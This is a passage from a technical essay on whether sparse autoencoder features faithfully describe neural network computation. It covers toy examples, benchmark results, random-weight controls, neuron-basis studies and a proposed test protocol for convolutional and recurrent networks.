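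Even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Three numbers are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a concept $c$ is either 1 or −1, the activation is $h = (c, 0, c)$, and the output is

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $c$, and the network gets it from $h_3$. Nothing reads $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero.

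Suppose a researcher tests the direction $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. Its inner product with the activation is 0.71 when $c = 1$ and −0.71 when $c = -1$, so it looks like a detector for the concept. The researcher then takes a run with $c = 1$ and replaces its value along this direction with the value from a run with $c = -1$. The activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, -1, 1)$ and the output changes from 1 to −1, as expected if the direction represents the concept. But $h_3$, the only number that normally affects the output, is still 1. The output changed because the edit moved $h_2$ to −1, a value it never takes in an unedited run.

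Deleting the direction lowers the output from 1 to 0, so this test does not reveal the mistake. A better check multiplies each coordinate's change between the two natural runs by its weight in the output. The products are 0, 0 and −2, so the whole difference between the outputs comes from the change in $h_3$.

Edits can also miss features that the network uses. If the network stores the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing.

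### Properties that can hold without faithfulness

The same example shows that a useful probe is not enough to establish faithfulness, because a linear probe can read the concept perfectly from $h_1$ even though $h_1$ has no effect on the output.

Stability across training runs does not establish faithfulness either. PCA finds the same directions whenever it is run on the same data, whether or not the network uses them. Instability is also weaker evidence against a dictionary than it might seem, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data. For example, four atoms at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle, and so can the same atoms rotated by 45 degrees, but no atom in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any atom in the other.

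Researchers most often report how well an SAE reconstructs activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the true features. It used artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But the TopK SAE found only 43 per cent of the true directions, and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common ones. If a network had relied on the rare features, these SAEs would have reconstructed its activations fairly well while missing most of what it used.

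The type of SAE made a large difference. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch instead of the number for each vector, recovered three. The number of active atoms, $k$, also matters. In another artificial test, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with $k = 20$ and 23.4 per cent with $k = 50$. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a convolutional layer in advance, and a good reconstruction does not show that the chosen $k$ is right.

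Readable features can be misleading because their labels may be broader than what the features respond to, or because the features may come from the data rather than from anything the network has learned.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied overly broad labels. They gave a language model 15 text snippets that activate a feature in Gemma 2 2B, asked it to write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high readability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human raters judged 79 per cent of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated the feature. On average, features from larger dictionaries responded to fewer of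 the new texts. A researcher who deletes a feature that misses such texts removes the concept from only some of the places where it occurs, and may wrongly conclude that the network does not need the concept.

### Readable features in random transformers

An untrained network can still have readable features. Bricken and colleagues compared a trained one-layer transformer with a random one, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) later made a similar comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

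They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three kinds of untrained copy. For two of these, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance, but one of the two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random embedding for each token every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

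A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the highlighted tokens in a set of texts matched each feature's activity. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the control with random embeddings scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

A simple extra measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

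$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. This value rose with depth in the trained networks, while features in the random networks stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

Heap and colleagues also partly defend SAEs, arguing that an SAE may correctly describe what a random network does to its input, such as preserving the sparse structure that text already has. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, whose SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess transformer than from a random one. Their explanation is that rare words carry meaning by themselves, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the input.

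If that is right, the random-weight control matters most for image classifiers. Olshausen and Field showed that photographs are full of sparse edges before any network processes them, and random filters may preserve many of those edges. A Sokoban plan is not visible in the image of the board, so a copy of the Sokoban network with random weights is unlikely to contain readable features for the plan.

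### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. One version fixed the atoms in random directions and trained the encoder. A second fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained the atoms. A third let the atoms change but kept each one's overlap with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table compares scores for fully trained SAEs and these restricted versions.

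| Test | Trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifiers that use a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is not fully random, because its atoms can still learn. An atom that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can also have an overlap of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to a random one, so training could still turn each atom substantially toward almost any direction. Fully frozen atoms can't change direction at all, which makes them the stricter baseline.

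The last row matters most for premise 4 because, of these tests, editing comes closest to testing faithfulness. Restricted SAEs probably do well on it partly because an edit can use many features at once, and a large set of random directions can be combined to approximate almost any direction. The experiment shows that a good average score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that trained features are faithful, though it does not show that they are unfaithful. Tests of a specific prediction about a single feature, such as Bricken and colleagues' removal of the Arabic-script feature, are harder to pass by chance.

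### Probes, seeds and false discoveries

Claims that SAE features are useful often depend on a weak comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe early results on Gemma in which classifiers using SAE features beat classifiers using the model's activation at the last token. The SAE's advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary classifiers use every token, weighted by attention. In a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen language, directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. Erdogan and Lucic's equivariant SAEs often gave better probes despite worse reconstructions, which is another sign that these measures are only loosely connected.

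Defenders reply that classification is the wrong way to judge SAEs. Training a probe requires someone to choose a concept and label examples of it, whereas an SAE can turn up candidate concepts that nobody had thought of. This is a good reason to use SAEs for exploration, but someone still has to test the candidates.

Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of SAEs. How serious it looks depends on how researchers match the features. Wang and colleagues compared features by their activity and found close matches between two sets of SAEs for the same Pythia model, while Young compared atoms by direction and found almost none. Tiling can make atoms move without any loss, as in the example of the circle. But the network's weights are fixed, so an atom that appears in only one run depends partly on the SAE's training. Deleting the matched features and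 comparing the effects is a fairer test than comparing directions.

Searching thousands of features for a link with some label creates a different problem, since a few will match by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls these false discoveries with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the label. A classifier receives the features and their knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights it gives to feature $j$ and its knockoff, the feature's score is

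$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a margin of $t$ or more therefore estimates how many of those that win by the same margin are false. The method uses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept on average. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M and looked for links with positive or negative sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 features. At most 11 features can have lost by the same margin, since a twelfth would have broken the rule.

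Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, which overstates the result. A feature for Arabic script can be real even though it doesn't predict the sentiment of an English review. The guarantee is also only approximate, because the knockoffs come from a Gaussian distribution, while SAE coefficients are never negative and are often exactly zero. More importantly, the method tests for association with a label, so it would accept $h_1$ in the three-number example, although the network never uses it.

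### What the network's own units achieve

SAEs became popular partly because the units of InceptionV1 had looked so tangled. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who first presented that evidence, now rejects it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) returns to an example from *Zoom In* in which the network seemed to store a car feature in units for dogs, and finds that no later unit reads the car back out. The news summary *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the unit that responds to cats and cars is now explained as a detector for a V shape common to both. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by treating the set of inputs that activates a unit as a concept in its own right. Whether the unit has several meanings then depends on the words people have for that set.

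Cammarata accepts that the last layers of the original InceptionV1 are hard to read but attributes this to the architecture. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were interpretable. After changes that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of those units were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broad units, such as one for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate units for particular kinds. Under superposition, a network with too few units would instead combine unrelated features.

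Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. These audits are preliminary, and the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and how broadly one defines a single job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases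 or fewer. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but most of them represented something related to that fact.

These neurons also perform fairly well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but steered models about as well as trained methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

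Sparsity is more contested in larger models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one Qwen model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. A full explanation of one prediction could therefore get longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable.

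Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study in which Szegedy and colleagues found individual units in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of units.

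### A higher standard for convolutional dictionaries

All this makes channels a stronger alternative to SAE features in convolutional networks. Channels also have the advantage that the network certainly computes them, though researchers still have to establish what each one means and how much the network depends on it.

Much of the evidence from transformers also compares SAE features with coordinates of the residual stream, so it is weaker evidence about convolutional channels than it seems. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs to compress many features into few dimensions, while superposition in the MLP neurons would cause too much interference. A convolutional channel after a ReLU is more like an MLP neuron than a residual coordinate. So even if SAEs beat residual coordinates, they may fail to beat convolutional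 channels, as they did in Sokoban.

Some convolutional networks have a residual stream. In ConvNeXt, which Sharma used to classify aircraft, each block adds its output to a running total, so an SAE is more likely to be useful there. The deep layers of the original InceptionV1 are also good candidates for an SAE because their channels are hard to interpret, whatever the cause.

Researchers may also have underrated channels by labelling them only from the images that activate them. For example, if the layer after a "double curve" detector treats its two curves the same way, that channel describes the network better than the separate curve features in Gorton's SAE do.

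### Whether success on transformers carries over

The best argument that dictionary learning carries over is that recurrent language models such as Mamba, like transformers, have a residual stream that their layers write to by addition. The reasons to expect sparse, overlapping directions depend more on this shared structure than on attention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to another layer, which suggests that directions in the stream are stable. Pythia's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia model, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed Mamba's answers by overwriting names along directions. If a feature is faithful in Pythia and Mamba has one with nearly the same activity, it is reasonable to expect that Mamba uses its feature too.

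But features with similar activity may still be used differently, and the closest matches were single-token features of the kind that random networks also have. Mamba also moves information between tokens differently than transformers do, through its short convolutions and recurrent state.

The case against carry-over starts with the limited evidence that features are faithful even in transformers. SAEs with random parts did about as well as trained ones on the standard benchmarks, so passing those benchmarks is weak evidence of faithfulness. Better evidence comes from edits to particular features at particular places, mostly in the residual stream, but it doesn't cover arrangements across grid squares or a memory that later steps overwrite. In the larger Qwen model, Young's dictionary reconstructed the recurrent state well, but replacing what the model writes with the dictionary's atoms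 worked no better than deleting it.

Directions may not have fixed meanings even in transformers. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Because these vectors were trained to have such effects, they may push activations to places that the model never reaches by itself, like $h_2$ in the three-number example. They still show that a direction's effect at one strength does not reliably predict its effect at another. This dependence on strength arises naturally in the small GRUs that store order as magnitude.

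The success of SAEs on transformers is a fair reason to try them on the residual stream of a recurrent language model. It is a weak reason to trust them on the channels of an image classifier, and hardly a reason to trust them on a recurrent state. In each case, the features still need testing in the network they are supposed to describe.

### A test protocol for a new architecture

Researchers could first run the network on the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse it performs. This rules out a dictionary that omits something the network needs, but how serious the damage looks depends on the scale. A common score compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the layer to zero. If zeroing raises the loss from 2 to 10 and the SAE raises it to 2.4, the SAE has "recovered" 95 per cent of the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that figures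 like this hide serious damage. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a language model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that SAEs could still be useful. For a game-playing network, researchers could compare the number of levels it solves with the SAE inserted to the number it solved at earlier points in training.

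The next step is to edit single features while leaving the reconstruction error in place. Before each edit, researchers should use the feature's label to predict what will change and what will stay the same. Edits of equal size in random directions show how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. Using coefficients from real runs keeps the edit closer to the network's normal range, and trying several strengths guards against the effect that Hewitt found. Researchers should also check that the change passes through the same pathway that the unedited network uses. These controls rule out features that accompany a behaviour without causing it, and edits that work only by damaging the network.

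Researchers should then try the same predictions and edits on channels, on probes trained with labels, and on an SAE with frozen random atoms, editing the same number of units each time. The SAE has added little if channels do as well, and the test is too easy if random atoms do. Screening thousands of features for a link with a label also requires a correction for multiple testing, such as knockoffs. Because neighbouring grid squares and successive time steps are not independent, researchers should treat each whole image or game as one sample when they apply the correction.

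Researchers can rule out features that come from the data alone by comparing the trained network with a copy that has random weights. The random weights should be about the same size as the trained ones, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can compare the two networks on readability and prediction, but not on the effects of edits, because the random copy's outputs are meaningless.

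Retraining the SAE from several seeds lets researchers rule out atoms that depend on a particular seed. Retraining the network as well shows whether a feature comes from the task or is specific to one set of weights. Researchers should match features across runs by the effects of editing them, and should allow for spatial shifts if the atoms are more than one square wide.

The remaining tests concern position and time. When an image moves by whole grid steps, any SAE's code moves with it, so smaller shifts and positions near the border are more informative. Editing the feature at its new position also helps, because it shows whether the effect has moved too. For a recurrent network, researchers have to repeat the edit at several time steps and check the next few states to see whether the change persists or is overwritten. These tests catch features whose meaning depends on where or when they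 are active, as well as features that look unused only because neighbouring positions or later updates restore them.

Researchers have carried out parts of this protocol, but on different networks.

| Test | Convolutional networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Running on reconstructions | Sharma's aircraft classifier | Single writes to the state, replaced by Young's atoms |
| Editing features | Aircraft classifier, ResNet-18, SDXL (in its transformer blocks) | Young's state dictionaries |
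| Channels and probes | Curve units in InceptionV1, compared by their responses | Channels and probes in Sokoban, compared by prediction |
| Random-weight copy | Missing from Gorton's study of InceptionV1 | Missing from Wang and colleagues' study of Mamba |
| Several seeds | Several L1 penalties on InceptionV1 | Young's retrained SAE, with few recurring atoms |
| Position and time | Edits to one square, all squares or neighbouring squares | Edits in one or several loops of Ouro and Huginn, without a dictionary |

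Of the missing tests, a comparison with a random-weight copy of the network would be the easiest to run. For InceptionV1, this would involve training SAEs like Gorton's on a copy with random filters and measuring how their features respond to the same artificial curves. If the random network also produced curve features at orientations between those of the known units, the "missing" curve detectors would be weak evidence about what InceptionV1 had learned.
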